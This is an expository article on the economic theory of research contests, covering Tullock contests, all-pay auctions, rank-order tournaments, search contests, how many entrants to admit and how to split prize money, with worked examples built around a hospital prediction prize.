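# Economic theory of research contests and tournament incentives

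## What a research contest is and how economists model one

A research contest is a competition in which someone offers a reward for the best, or the first, solution to a stated problem and lets many people try for it at their own expense. Governments have run such contests for finding longitude at sea and for driverless vehicles, and AI researchers often run them. The economic theory grew out of questions that had little to do with research. From the 1960s Gordon Tullock, and later Anne Krueger, studied the money that firms spend lobbying for monopolies and other favours. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen asked, among other things, why a company president earns so much more than a vice-president. In both settings people put in effort they cannot get back, and their reward depends on how they compare with each other. Economists call any such competition a contest, or a tournament, and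 apply the same few models to lawsuits, elections, promotions and science prizes.

Suppose a sponsor offers 100,000 dollars for the best method of predicting from hospital records which patients will return within a month. The sponsor sets the rules and pays the prize. The prize is winner-take-all, meaning the whole budget goes to first place. Effort is whatever a team puts in, such as hours and rented computers, and the cost of that effort is what it would have been worth to the team in its next best use. A team that turns down 9,000 dollars of paid work to enter bears a cost of 9,000 dollars whether it wins or loses.

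How much a team should spend depends on how much its rivals spend, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of spending choices in which no team would gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The basic models assume that every team knows the number of rivals and the value of the prize. They also assume that teams are equally able, which is seldom true of real entrants, and risk-neutral, meaning that they value one chance in a hundred of 100,000 dollars the same as 1,000 dollars in hand.

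In AI, research contests usually take the form of a shared task, in which all teams work on the same data and the same rule scores every entry. The organisers publish training data, such as old patient records that include what happened to each patient, and keep the outcomes secret for a further set of records, the test data. Teams send in predictions for the test data, and a program scores them against the true outcomes, for example by the percentage of correct answers. A team that had seen these outcomes could get a perfect score by memorising them, and its method might be useless for new patients. Many organisers show a public leaderboard, a table that ranks the entries by score, while the contest is running. They then award the prize on a separate batch of hidden data on which no team has had feedback.

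### The Tullock contest

Tullock's model, from 1980, works like a raffle. If team i spends effort xᵢ, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r sets how strongly effort affects a team's chance of winning. At r = 0, effort makes no difference. At r = 1, a team's chance equals its share of total effort, so a team that spends 20,000 dollars out of a total of 80,000 wins one time in four. At very high values of r, the biggest spender almost always wins.

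The equilibrium for r = 1 takes a few lines. Write V for the prize, x for one team's effort and X for what all its rivals spend together. The team's expected gain is V·x/(x + X) − x. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by X/(x + X)², so the team should go on spending until V·X/(x + X)² = 1, where the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize. Identical teams settle on the same effort, which means that X = (n − 1)x and x + X = nx. Substituting and solving gives

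x = V(n − 1)/n²

With two teams and a prize of 100,000 dollars, each spends 25,000. If one of them went up to 36,000, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59 per cent, which is worth about 9,000 dollars, and the extra effort would cost 11,000. Cutting back to 16,000 would save 9,000 and lose about 11,000 of expected prize. So both stay put. The same formula gives the figures for larger fields:

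| Teams | Effort per team | Total effort | Share of prize | Expected gain per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| 3 | $22,222 | $66,667 | 67% | $11,111 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | 80% | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | 90% | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | 99% | $10 |

Total effort is V(n − 1)/n, so it rises from 50 to 90 per cent of the prize as the field grows from two teams to ten, even though each team's effort falls. The last column helps predict how many teams will enter. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón uses a mechanism that goes back to Krueger, in which people keep entering as long as the contest pays better than their other work. If a team could make 4,000 dollars elsewhere in the same time, five teams will enter, and if it could make only 1,000, ten will.

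These efforts are proportional to r, so r = 0.5 halves them. The formula holds only up to r = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two teams and about 1.1 for ten. Above that, a team that followed it would lose money on average and would do better not to enter.

There is a decent argument that the chances of winning a research contest might work like those in a raffle. Suppose that each dollar buys one independent idea, all ideas come from the same pool, and the best idea wins. Each idea is then equally likely to be the best, so a team's chance of winning equals its share of the ideas. Corchón credits Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Baye and Hoppe (2003) with similar foundations for innovation tournaments and patent races.

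He is more doubtful about the formula's implication that if one contestant drops out, the odds between the remaining ones stay the same. His counterexample is a three-team league in which team 1 takes the title half of the time, but would take it every time if team 3 did not play. The same problem can arise in research. Suppose two teams use the same method and a third uses a different one, with each method equally likely to come out ahead. The third team wins half of the time and the other two a quarter each. If one of those two drops out, the other's chance doubles, while the third team's stays the same. In a raffle, both chances would rise in proportion, so the Tullock model fits best when teams' attempts are independent.

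### The all-pay auction

In the all-pay auction, the team with the highest effort always wins, and the losers still bear their costs. It would suit a prediction contest in which more work always produces a better model and the test is large enough to rank the models without error. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes it as the limit of the Tullock contest as r goes to infinity.

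No fixed level of effort can be an equilibrium here. If a rival is sure to spend 40,000 dollars, a team can win by spending 40,001. The rival would then spend 40,002, and the bidding would continue until it reached the value of the prize, V. At that point a team would do best to spend nothing, but then its rival could win with a single dollar. Teams therefore choose their effort at random. In the equilibrium where all n teams behave alike, each spends no more than x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)). A team that spends x then beats all n − 1 rivals with probability x/V, so its expected prize is x, the same as its cost.

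So every team expects to gain zero, and the teams together spend, on average, the full 100,000 dollars, whether there are two teams or ten. Individual spending is very uneven, though. With ten teams, each has about a 60 per cent chance of spending less than 1,000 dollars and a 7 per cent chance of spending more than 50,000. Baye and colleagues also found that with three or more equal contestants there are infinitely many other equilibria, in which some contestants spend nothing part or all of the time, but expected total spending is the same in all of them.

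Total spending can average 100,000 dollars and still be well above that in some contests. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculated in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that total spending exceeds the value of the prize half of the time with two contestants, and 44 per cent of the time as the number of contestants grows without limit. Someone who looked only at those cases might wrongly conclude that the contestants were bidding irrationally.

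### The Lazear–Rosen tournament

The third model explicitly includes luck, which plays some part in most research. In Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), each contestant's output is q = μ + ε, where μ is the level the contestant's effort achieves and ε is luck, drawn independently for each contestant. The contestant with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however narrow the margin. Reaching the level μ costs C(μ), and each further step costs more than the one before.

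In equilibrium two equal contestants choose the μ at which

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0)

The left side is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of output. On the right, g is the probability density of the difference between the two contestants' luck. A small increase in output changes who wins only if the two are nearly tied once luck is included, and g(0) measures how likely that is.

For example, two teams might compete for the 100,000 dollars, with output measured as accuracy in percentage points and each team's luck following a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. Then g(0) is about 0.14, so one more point of accuracy raises a team's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points and is worth about 14,100 dollars. Each team keeps improving its model until the next point would cost that much. If the standard deviation doubles to four points, perhaps because the hidden test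 set is small, an extra point is worth only about 7,050 dollars and both teams stop earlier.

The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. Paying 120,000 dollars to the winner and 20,000 to the loser would give the same incentive as paying 100,000 and nothing, but it would cost 40,000 dollars more. The extra money only makes entering more attractive. Lazear and Rosen explained executive pay in the same way. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he is promoted to president, though his skills surely have not, because the president's salary is a prize that keeps everybody below working for it.

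The condition holds only when luck plays a large enough role. With too little luck, g(0) is so high that the formula gives more effort than the prize justifies, and the steady equilibrium disappears. With no luck at all, the contest is an all-pay auction again. A sponsor can make teams work harder by using a more precise test, but past some point the added precision makes their efforts erratic.

### Rent dissipation and what the sponsor wants

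Economists call the prize in a contest a rent. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) defines rent dissipation as the contestants' total cost of competing divided by the value of the prize. In the running case, it is 0.5 for a two-team raffle, 0.9 for a ten-team raffle and, on average, 1 for the all-pay auction.

Actual effort can be higher or lower than these figures. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2012) covers the laboratory work on all three models. Dickson and colleagues note that experimental subjects have spent more than the prize was worth, while lobbyists often spend very little to win very large favours. They suggest that people may value each further dollar of prize less than the one before and weigh the prize separately from the effort. This would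 explain both patterns, because people would compete relatively hard for small prizes and relatively little for large ones. The explanation is theoretical, and they do not test it. If it is right, doubling a 100,000-dollar prize will bring in less than twice the work.

The word "dissipation" comes from the study of lobbying, where the spending produces nothing useful. Corchón argues that a planner who cared about general welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a research contest. Whether the spending in a research contest is useful depends on what the sponsor wants.

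Some sponsors want total effort. A foundation trying to draw people into a neglected field benefits from every team that learns the subject, including the ones that lose, so it should prefer ten teams doing 90,000 dollars of work in total to two teams doing 50,000. In the all-pay auction, though, total effort averages 100,000 dollars however many teams enter, so the foundation should be indifferent between two teams and ten. A hospital that will install one model and discard the rest cares only about the best entry. The formula for random effort in the all-pay auction implies that the highest single effort averages about 66,700 dollars with two teams and 52,600 with ten, so the hospital should prefer two.

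In the raffle of independent ideas, however, the two aims coincide, because the best of 90,000 ideas is likely to be better than the best of 50,000, no matter who had them. The aims diverge when effort has to go deep inside one team instead of adding up across teams. Contestants have no reason to care about this difference, because the prize rewards only rank. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) builds a model on it, in which teams pay for repeated draws and the sponsor should offer more when exceptionally good solutions are less rare.

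### Why sponsors use contests

A contest can buy less work than hiring a team directly for the same money. In the ten-team raffle, the sponsor pays 100,000 dollars and gets 90,000 dollars' worth of work, split among ten teams. Paying one good team 100,000 dollars would buy the full 100,000 dollars' worth, if the sponsor could be sure that the team did the work.

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, gives two reasons why ordinary contracts for research tend to fail: the sponsor cannot observe the research inputs, and a court cannot verify the outcome. If the contract pays for time, a team can bill for hours it spent on something else. If it pays for quality, the sponsor has a reason to call the solution mediocre once it has it, and no judge can tell who is right. A prize fixed in advance, say 100,000 dollars, avoids both problems. The sponsor owes the same amount whichever entry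 wins, so it gains nothing by understating the entries' quality, provided that it does pay somebody. The teams work because they want to win, so nobody has to monitor them.

Lazear and Rosen reach a similar conclusion by considering what is easy to measure. They recommend paying for effort where an employer can monitor it cheaply, and paying for output where that is easy to measure, as with salesmen. Rank is often easier to establish than either. A panel may agree that one proof or prototype is better than another long before it can say what either is worth. Lazear and Rosen also showed that with risk-neutral workers and a well-chosen gap between prizes, a tournament brings out the same effort as paying each worker for output, so in principle the sponsor loses nothing by using ranks.

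Taylor's argument does not fit the hospital's problem well, because a court could check accuracy on hidden data. The sponsor could promise 100,000 dollars to any team that reaches, say, 85 per cent. Lazear and Rosen found that a fixed standard can give the same incentive as a rival, but only if the sponsor sets the standard and the payment at the right levels. A sponsor with a new problem rarely knows whether 85 per cent is trivial or impossible. In a contest it does not have to guess, because the other teams' results set the standard.

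## How many entrants: effort, the best result and duplicated work

The hospital could admit two teams, ten, or anyone who registers. A larger field brings more attempts at the problem, but each team has a smaller chance of the prize and so may do less work, and a larger share of the work goes into losing entries. Much of the economic debate about this trade-off starts from the research tournament in Taylor's 1995 paper.

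In that model a team pays a fixed cost for every attempt, which economists call a draw because the quality of the result is random, with a known distribution. For the hospital, a draw might be one new modelling idea that costs 1,000 dollars in wages and computing to try. Teams cannot see each other's results. After each draw a team either submits its best result so far or pays for another draw, until a deadline ends the search. The best submission wins a prize fixed in advance. In the only equilibrium, every team sets the same quality threshold and stops as soon as a draw reaches it.

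Taylor concluded that each team does less research as the number of rivals grows, and that a sponsor should therefore limit entry. The claim about effort is wrong for short contests with cheap draws, which weakens the argument for limiting entry.

### Search without a limit on draws

The claim does hold when teams can draw as often as they like, a case that Ozdenoren and Erkurt solved exactly. Take a team whose best result sits right at the threshold. Its rivals will all keep going until they have something better, so this result cannot win, and the team gives up nothing by continuing. A result above the threshold puts the team on a par with its N − 1 rivals. It then wins one time in N on average, so such a result is worth W/N, where W is the prize. Teams set the threshold where the chance of clearing it, multiplied by W/N, just covers the cost c of a draw:

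1 − F(threshold) = Nc/W

F(x) is the share of draws below quality x, so the left side is the chance that a single draw is good enough to submit.

If the prize is 100,000 dollars and each draw costs 1,000 dollars, each team in a two-team contest keeps drawing until it gets a result in the top 2 per cent, which takes 50 draws on average. In a ten-team contest, each team stops at a result in the top 10 per cent, which takes 10 draws on average. In both contests the teams expect to make 100 draws in total, at a cost of 100,000 dollars, so no team expects a profit. These results don't depend on how much the quality of ideas varies.

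The number of teams does affect the sponsor's result. Submissions are spread evenly over the accepted range, so the best of N submissions lies, on average, a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the way down from the top. With two teams the accepted range is the top 2 per cent of draws, which puts the best submission at the top 0.67 per cent. With ten teams the range is the top 10 per cent, which puts it at the top 0.91 per cent. The hospital therefore gets a better model from two teams than from ten for the same money. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that this is true for any distribution of quality, even if the sponsor adjusts the prize to the number of teams. If one team leaves and the others raise their threshold until total cost returns to its earlier level, the best entry improves. A single team would not work, because without rivals it could submit its first draw and collect the prize.

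The extra teams lower the quality of the sponsor's result because no team knows when another has already found something excellent, so each keeps searching until it has a good result of its own. Suppose the hospital could instead hire one searcher and trust it to hold out for a given standard. The searcher would need 75 draws on average to match the winner of the two-team contest, so 25,000 of the two teams' 100,000 dollars went on duplicated work. It would need 55 draws to match the winner of the ten-team contest, judged by average rank, so 45,000 dollars went on duplication there. Both figures are well below the cost of the losing entries, which is 50,000 dollars with two teams and 90,000 with ten. The losers' draws were not all wasted, since any of them might have turned up the best result.

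### Search with only a few draws

Most contests have a deadline, and a team may have time for only a few serious attempts. Let a be the share of draws that fall below the threshold. When each team can make at most k draws and keep the best, Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equilibrium condition is

c/W = (1 − a) · [(1 − a^(kN)) / (N(1 − a^k)) − a^(k(N−1))]

The right side is the increase in the chance of winning from one more draw, for a team whose best result is exactly at the threshold. The draw exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − a. Inside the bracket, the first term is the team's average chance of winning if the draw exceeds the threshold. The second is its chance of winning with its current result, which is the probability that all k draws of every rival fall below the threshold.

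Suppose each of the hospital's teams has time for two draws. With two teams, the formula puts the threshold at the top 10.3 per cent. A team whose first draw lands exactly on the threshold would win 81 per cent of the time if it stopped. A second draw would beat the threshold about one time in ten, and the team would then win 90 per cent of the time. The second draw is therefore worth about 1,000 dollars, which is what it costs.

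If a third team enters and nobody changes the threshold, the first draw wins only 65 per cent of the time, because two rivals now have to fall short. A result above the threshold wins 82 per cent of the time. Both chances have fallen, but the gap between them has widened from about 10 percentage points to 17, so the second draw is now worth about 1,740 dollars and still costs 1,000. The teams therefore raise the threshold to the top 7.6 per cent.

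Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace Taylor's mistake to one equation in his technical appendix. The equation accounts for the drop in each team's expected share of the prize when another team joins, but not for the added risk of stopping with a middling result. The missing term is proportional to the profit that teams expect, which can be large when draws are limited. For example, two teams with two draws each can spend at most 4,000 dollars in total competing for a prize of 100,000 dollars. Without a limit, competition drives the expected profit to zero, and the missing term disappears.

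Taylor himself has since corrected the claim. According to Ozdenoren and Erkurt, a June 2026 working paper by Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently identifies the same omission in a continuous-time version of the model. In that version, the number of teams at which they are pickiest falls as the contest gets longer, so in a long contest each new team discourages the rest.

The two formulas give these figures for the running example. Positions are shares of all possible draws, counted from the top.

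| Teams | Threshold, no limit | Average best entry, no limit | Threshold, two draws | Average best entry, two draws | Total spending, two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.67% | 10.3% | 20% | $3,800 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.75% | 7.6% | 14% | $5,800 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91% | 4.2% | 4.8% | $19,600 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.98% | 5.4% | 1.0% | $97,300 |

When each team can make up to two draws, the quality threshold at which it accepts its first draw rises with the number of teams until there are about 28. Beyond that, the chance of winning is so slim that a second draw becomes less worthwhile, and the threshold falls. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the threshold has at most one peak as the number of teams grows, whatever the limit on draws.

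The limit on draws also gives the sponsor a reason to admit more teams. With two draws each, two teams give the hospital at most four ideas to choose from, however large the prize, while ten teams give it up to twenty. In Taylor's model, the sponsor can also charge entry fees, which recover the profit that teams would otherwise keep in a short contest. In the two-team case, each team would pay up to about 48,100 dollars to take part.

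Whether the extra ideas are worth their cost depends on how much better the best ones are. Ozdenoren and Erkurt use the Pareto distribution, in which a result in the top share s of draws has a value of s^(−t), and a larger t means a heavier tail. At t = 0.1, a result in the top 0.1 per cent is worth only about 26 per cent more than one in the top 1 per cent. At t = 0.9, it is worth about eight times as much. If all teams use both draws, going from two teams to ten makes the best entry about 16 per cent more valuable in the first case and more than four times as valuable in the second. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that, when draws are limited and the tail is heavy enough, the ideal number of teams is larger than any given number. They illustrate the combination of a tight deadline and very unequal payoffs with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that backed several Covid vaccine candidates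 in parallel, but they do not test the model on data.

### Two finalists or many independent attempts

In several other models, a sponsor should also admit exactly two contestants. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) reached this conclusion in a model that extends Taylor's to firms of unequal ability, and Che and Gale (2003) in one where firms choose how much to invest in quality. Fullerton and McAfee add that a small contest is cheaper to run and judge. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) review this literature in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. It is mainly concerned with the incentive effect of entry, which is the change in each contestant's effort when one more joins.

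Yet sponsors mostly open their contests to many entrants. The Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for improving the company's film recommendations by 10 per cent, drew submissions from 5,169 individuals and teams. In 2000 Goldcorp, a Canadian mining company, offered 500,000 dollars for help in finding gold in a poorly performing mine. More than 1,400 people took part, and the contest led to 44 new productive targets.

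One defence of open entry is the parallel-path effect, the sponsor's gain from having more independent attempts when only the best one matters. In the Lazear–Rosen example, luck had a standard deviation of two percentage points of accuracy. If ten teams all work as hard as two would, the best of the ten will beat the best of the two by about 1.95 points on average, through luck alone. So the hospital gains from the eight extra teams unless their presence reduces everyone's effort enough to lower accuracy by more than 1.95 points. If the standard deviation is only half a point, the margin shrinks to 0.49 points and the case for two teams is much stronger.

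Terwiesch and Xu (2008) model both effects together. Either open or restricted entry can be better, depending on the parameters, and the best number of entrants is larger than it would be if only incentives mattered. Their most relevant case for research is a problem where nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so no contestant has reason to think its expertise is worth more than a rival's.

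*On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* shows that adding contestants does not always reduce effort. Effort rises if good luck is common and falls if it is rare. The winner of a large field will almost certainly have been lucky, so the effect of extra effort depends on how many rivals are bunched near the top. When many are, a little more effort gets a team past several of them. Suppose that luck ranges from 0 to 1 in the Lazear–Rosen model. If its probability density rises in a straight line from zero at the bottom to its maximum at the top, going from two contestants to ten raises the return on an extra unit of output by about 42 per cent. If the density instead falls in a straight line from its maximum at the bottom to zero at the top, the return falls by about 57 per cent. A sponsor will rarely know which case applies.

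### Evidence from programming contests

Separating the two effects in practice requires many contests on the same problem with different numbers of entrants. TopCoder, a company that runs software contests for corporate clients, also holds regular events that provide them. Programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. A typical event attracts several hundred people, whom TopCoder divides into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room in a division gets the same problems, but cash prizes depend on rank within the room. A program tests each solution for accuracy, and a correct answer earns more points the sooner it arrives.

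Boudreau and colleagues analysed 9,661 of these room-level contests on 645 problems, or about 15 rooms per problem. Since 2004 the company has assigned people to rooms at random, after members objected to an earlier scheme that sorted them by rating. In an earlier version of the study, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani say the assignment was not perfectly random. They checked the results using the time of day each contest started, which affects how many people turn up.

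They measured uncertainty using TopCoder's own labels, which assign each problem to one or more of 16 knowledge categories, such as graph theory, geometry and sorting. A problem in a single category usually has a textbook method. About half of the problems combine several categories, which makes it less clear where to begin. The programmers do not see the labels.

More competitors lowered scores across the whole range, and in absolute terms the drop was larger towards the top. The best score in the room held up better than the rest, as one would expect if extra entrants also bring more chances of an exceptional solution. Boudreau and colleagues found the loss of effort and the benefit of additional attempts to be of comparable size. On problems from a single category, the loss of effort outweighed the additional attempts, while on problems that combined several, adding competitors raised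 the best score.

Uncertainty made the additional attempts more valuable and reduced the harm that extra entrants did to incentives. The earlier version of the study suggests that the harm was smaller because, when a problem has several possible approaches, a new entrant is a serious rival only to those who chose the same good approach.

This is the best field evidence on the question in the literature discussed here, but it covers a narrow range of contest sizes. According to the earlier version, the rooms held 15 to 20 people, so the study compares a fairly crowded contest with a slightly more crowded one. It does not show whether a sponsor should prefer two finalists to ten, or 1,000 entrants to 100. The study also infers effort from scores. Everybody had the same 75 minutes, so effort meant concentration, and nobody had to decide whether to spend three months or rent more computers. Those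 decisions make duplicated work expensive in a research contest, and they may respond more strongly to the number of entrants.

### Shortlists

A sponsor can keep registration open but limit the contest by choosing finalists before the work begins. The question of how many entrants to admit has become more pressing since language models made it easy to produce a passable entry. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, report that after ChatGPT was released, competition rose sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, and on Freelancer, a marketplace for paid tasks.

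In their model, contestants differ in ability, and more able contestants reach the same performance at lower cost. The sponsor ranks everyone who registers, for example by past ratings, and admits the top m. It then announces the ability of the best person it turned away as a cut-off score, so the finalists know that all their rivals are at least that able. The finalist with the best performance wins the whole prize.

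With a very large number of registrants, the highest performance approaches a fraction m/(2m − 1) of what the ablest person could achieve by spending the full value of the prize, where m is the number of finalists. The fraction is two-thirds with two finalists, about 53 per cent with ten, and one-half without a shortlist, so a shortlist of two improves the best entry by a third compared with no shortlist. These fractions match the average highest effort, as a share of the prize, in an all-pay auction between m equally able contestants, because the top few out of thousands of registrants are almost equally able.

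Total performance, on the other hand, does not depend on the length of the shortlist. The finalists face tougher opponents and work harder, and under the model's linear costs this exactly makes up for the work that the others no longer do. Shortlisting two finalists does, however, reduce the share of work that goes into losing entries from about one-half to one-third.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a sponsor that has only a very noisy measure of ability, with a 40 per cent weight on a random number. The two-person shortlist still beat open entry for all three ability distributions they tried. They give an example of a small field where a longer shortlist is better.

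The bigger weakness is that performance in this model depends only on ability and effort. Without luck, there is no parallel-path effect, so the model can't be used to argue against a large field on a problem where nobody knows what will work. A shortlist may do the most harm on such problems, because past ratings reward people for knowing the established methods. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of InnoCentive, a website where firms post research problems, which found that solvers were more likely to succeed the further the problem lay from their own field. A shortlist based on reputation in the field would have excluded many of these solvers.

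TopCoder's rooms are a compromise between the two. Hundreds of people attempt each problem, but each competes directly with at most 19 others. The company adopted the format partly because it feared that a single field of several hundred would discourage people, though it has to pay a set of prizes for each room.

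## One prize or several

In the examples so far, the winner took all of the hospital's 100,000 dollars in prize money. Many sponsors divide the money instead. In 1902 Francis Galton proposed three to one as the best ratio for splitting 100 pounds between a first and a second prize, but he never said what the sponsor wanted to achieve. The best split depends on the sponsor's aim, the contestants' costs and the kind of luck involved. This section covers only models in which prizes depend on final results, and leaves out interim prizes and prizes for write-ups.

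### What a second prize does

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) models a contest between contestants who differ in ability. Each contestant knows its own ability but only the probability distribution of its rivals' abilities. The contestant who exerts the most effort wins the first prize, and the one who exerts the second most wins the second. The sponsor has a fixed budget and wants to maximize total effort.

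If each unit of work costs a team c dollars, its equilibrium effort is

effort = A(c)·V₁ + B(c)·V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the two prizes. A(c) is positive and rises with ability, so a larger first prize makes everybody work harder, the ablest most of all. B(c) is positive for weak and middling teams but negative for the ablest. A very able team seldom comes second, and a larger second prize reduces what it gains by coming first.

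Suppose three teams compete for the hospital's money, and each team's cost per unit of work is equally likely to be anything from 50 cents to one dollar. The formulas then give these amounts of work:

| Team's cost per unit | One prize of $100,000 | Two prizes of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 154,500 units | 61,400 units |
| 75 cents | 30,100 units | 42,500 units |
| 90 cents | 4,300 units | 18,900 units |
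| Average total, three teams | 136,400 units | 115,900 units |

A second prize gets more work out of the weaker teams, but it reduces the work of the stronger teams by more. Moldovanu and Sela proved that this holds for any distribution of ability when costs are linear (each unit of work costs a team the same) or concave (each further unit costs less than the one before).

A second prize can be worthwhile when costs are convex, meaning each further unit of effort costs more than the last. A team that rents computers at a constant price has roughly linear costs, while one whose members already work at weekends has convex costs. When costs are convex, the ablest team is already working at a level where extra effort is expensive, so a smaller first prize reduces its effort relatively little. The weaker teams can add effort at a lower cost, so they respond more to the change in prizes. If costs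 rise with the square of effort in the three-team example, the best split is about 63,000 dollars for first place and 37,000 for second. A second prize can still be worthwhile when entry fees keep out the weakest teams.

By the same formulas, though, the 63–37 split raises total effort by only about 4 per cent over a single prize, while the average effort behind the best entry falls by about 12 per cent. A foundation that wants many people to work on a problem might accept that trade, but the hospital should not, because it will use only the best model.

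Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, identifies exactly when a single prize is better than any other division. If effort costs are quadratic and abilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, a single prize is best with up to four contestants, and several prizes are best with five or more. A single prize is also never optimal in a sufficiently large contest if the marginal cost of effort starts near zero. Zhang finds that the best intensity of competition is higher when abilities are more spread out. Abilities are closer together in Moldovanu and Sela's example, which is why it favours two prizes with only three contestants.

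### Luck

Luck can keep the ablest team from winning a research contest. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) extends the Lazear–Rosen tournament, where output is effort plus luck, to several prizes. All contestants are equally able, so in equilibrium they work equally hard and luck alone decides the ranking. As with a single prize, extra effort raises a team's prize only if it moves the team past a rival, so the incentive to work depends on how close the results are at each rank.

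When luck follows a bell curve, a single prize is best, because the gaps between the top few results are modest and a little more effort has a fair chance of changing who comes first. Under a power law, a distribution with a very heavy tail, the leader is usually far ahead, so extra effort rarely changes the winner. It may well keep a team out of last place, though, because results bunch together at the bottom. The best scheme then pays every team except the last the same amount.

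Dividing the prize money can make a large difference to incentives. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples with ten teams, half as many results reach any given level as reach half that level. If one unit of output equals the smallest possible stroke of luck, another unit raises a team's expected winnings by about 1,800 dollars with a single 100,000-dollar prize and by about 9,100 dollars with nine prizes of 11,111 dollars.

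The best number of prizes depends on the failure rate, the chance that a team's luck stops at a given level if it has already got that far. If this rate rises throughout, one prize is best. If it falls throughout, it is best to give prizes to all but the last team. If it first rises and then falls, the best number of equal prizes lies in between and grows with the number of contestants. For two such distributions in the paper, the best number with ten contestants is three for one and four or five for the other.

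The argument for sharing prizes when results have heavy tails assumes that effort adds the same fixed amount to a lucky result as to an unlucky one. Research results often do have heavy tails, but the assumption is doubtful for breakthroughs, where another month of work is more likely to allow a new attempt than to slightly improve an old one.

The search contest of the previous section treats effort as new attempts, and there the division hardly matters. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that only two quantities affect the equilibrium, the average prize and the prize for last place. When teams can draw as often as they like, a result exactly at the threshold, which always comes last, earns the last prize instead of nothing, and a result above it earns the average prize. The condition for the threshold becomes

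chance of clearing it × (average prize − last prize) = cost of a draw

In the earlier ten-team example, each team therefore still keeps working until it has a result in the top 10 per cent if the sponsor pays nine prizes instead of one. If the sponsor gives 5,000 dollars of the budget to the last team, each team stops at a result in the top 20 per cent and does half as much research. The argument does not apply directly to contests with only a few draws, because a result at the threshold might beat rivals who ran out of attempts.

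These models also assume that contestants are risk-neutral. But a small team living on its savings may value the second $50,000 less than the first, and so prefer a good chance of a moderate prize to a slim chance of a large one. Moldovanu and Sela conjecture that several prizes are best if contestants are sufficiently risk-averse, but do not prove it, because the equilibrium becomes hard to compute.

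### Risks that contestants choose

Research teams also have some control over how much luck affects their results. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive design. One entrant, *Cycloped*, relied on a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty* was the first tank locomotive and could have beaten every other entrant or failed badly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won.

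*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin 2025) starts from the all-pay auction, in which teams vary their effort at random, to introduce a model in which equally able contestants choose both effort and risk. If costs are convex, a single prize produces the lowest average effort of any prize schedule. With three teams and quadratic costs, two equal prizes produce about 11 per cent more. The teams' total effort costs equal the full value of the prizes on average in both cases, but a single prize makes effort more variable, which yields less work for the same cost.

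Kim and colleagues then let each team add any random noise to its output, as long as the noise averages zero and output cannot fall below zero. A team that wants an unpredictable result can work steadily and take risks with the design, so a single prize no longer wastes effort. A single prize then maximises average effort if costs are convex, concave, or switch once between the two.

With convex costs, the model implies that average effort is the same under every prize schedule that pays nothing to the last team. The best entry, however, is better with a single prize. In the three-team example, it is on average a third better than with two equal prizes. A sponsor that dislikes variable results may still want to split the prize money. The model also lets teams choose any fair gamble, whereas real teams choose among a few methods, and the riskier ones may be worse on average.

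The sponsor's aim can matter as much as the contestants' costs. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies a platform that rewards writers by showing their work to readers, with each writer's share of the views depending on rank. The writers are equally able, cannot choose their risk, and have costs proportional to some power of quality, so costs may be concave or convex. If the platform wants the highest average quality of all submissions, convex costs favour equal prizes for all but the lowest-ranked writer. If it cares only about the quality of what readers see, a single prize is best whether costs are concave or convex.

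With three writers and quadratic costs, moving from one prize to two equal ones raises the average quality of submissions by about 11 per cent but lowers the average quality of what readers see by about 17 per cent. A platform that values both has an objective that is neither convex nor concave, a case on which earlier work offered little guidance. Golrezaei and colleagues proved that the best prize schedule for such a platform has at most three levels: a first prize at least as large as the others, equal prizes for the middle ranks, and nothing for the last. Schedules of this form are also best for many other aims.

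### Prizes in proportion to performance

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, describe two laboratory tests of Moldovanu and Sela's theory. In Freeman and Gelber's experiment, participants solved more mazes in total with several prizes than with one. Müller and Schotter's results generally supported the theory, though low-ability subjects dropped out more often than it predicts.

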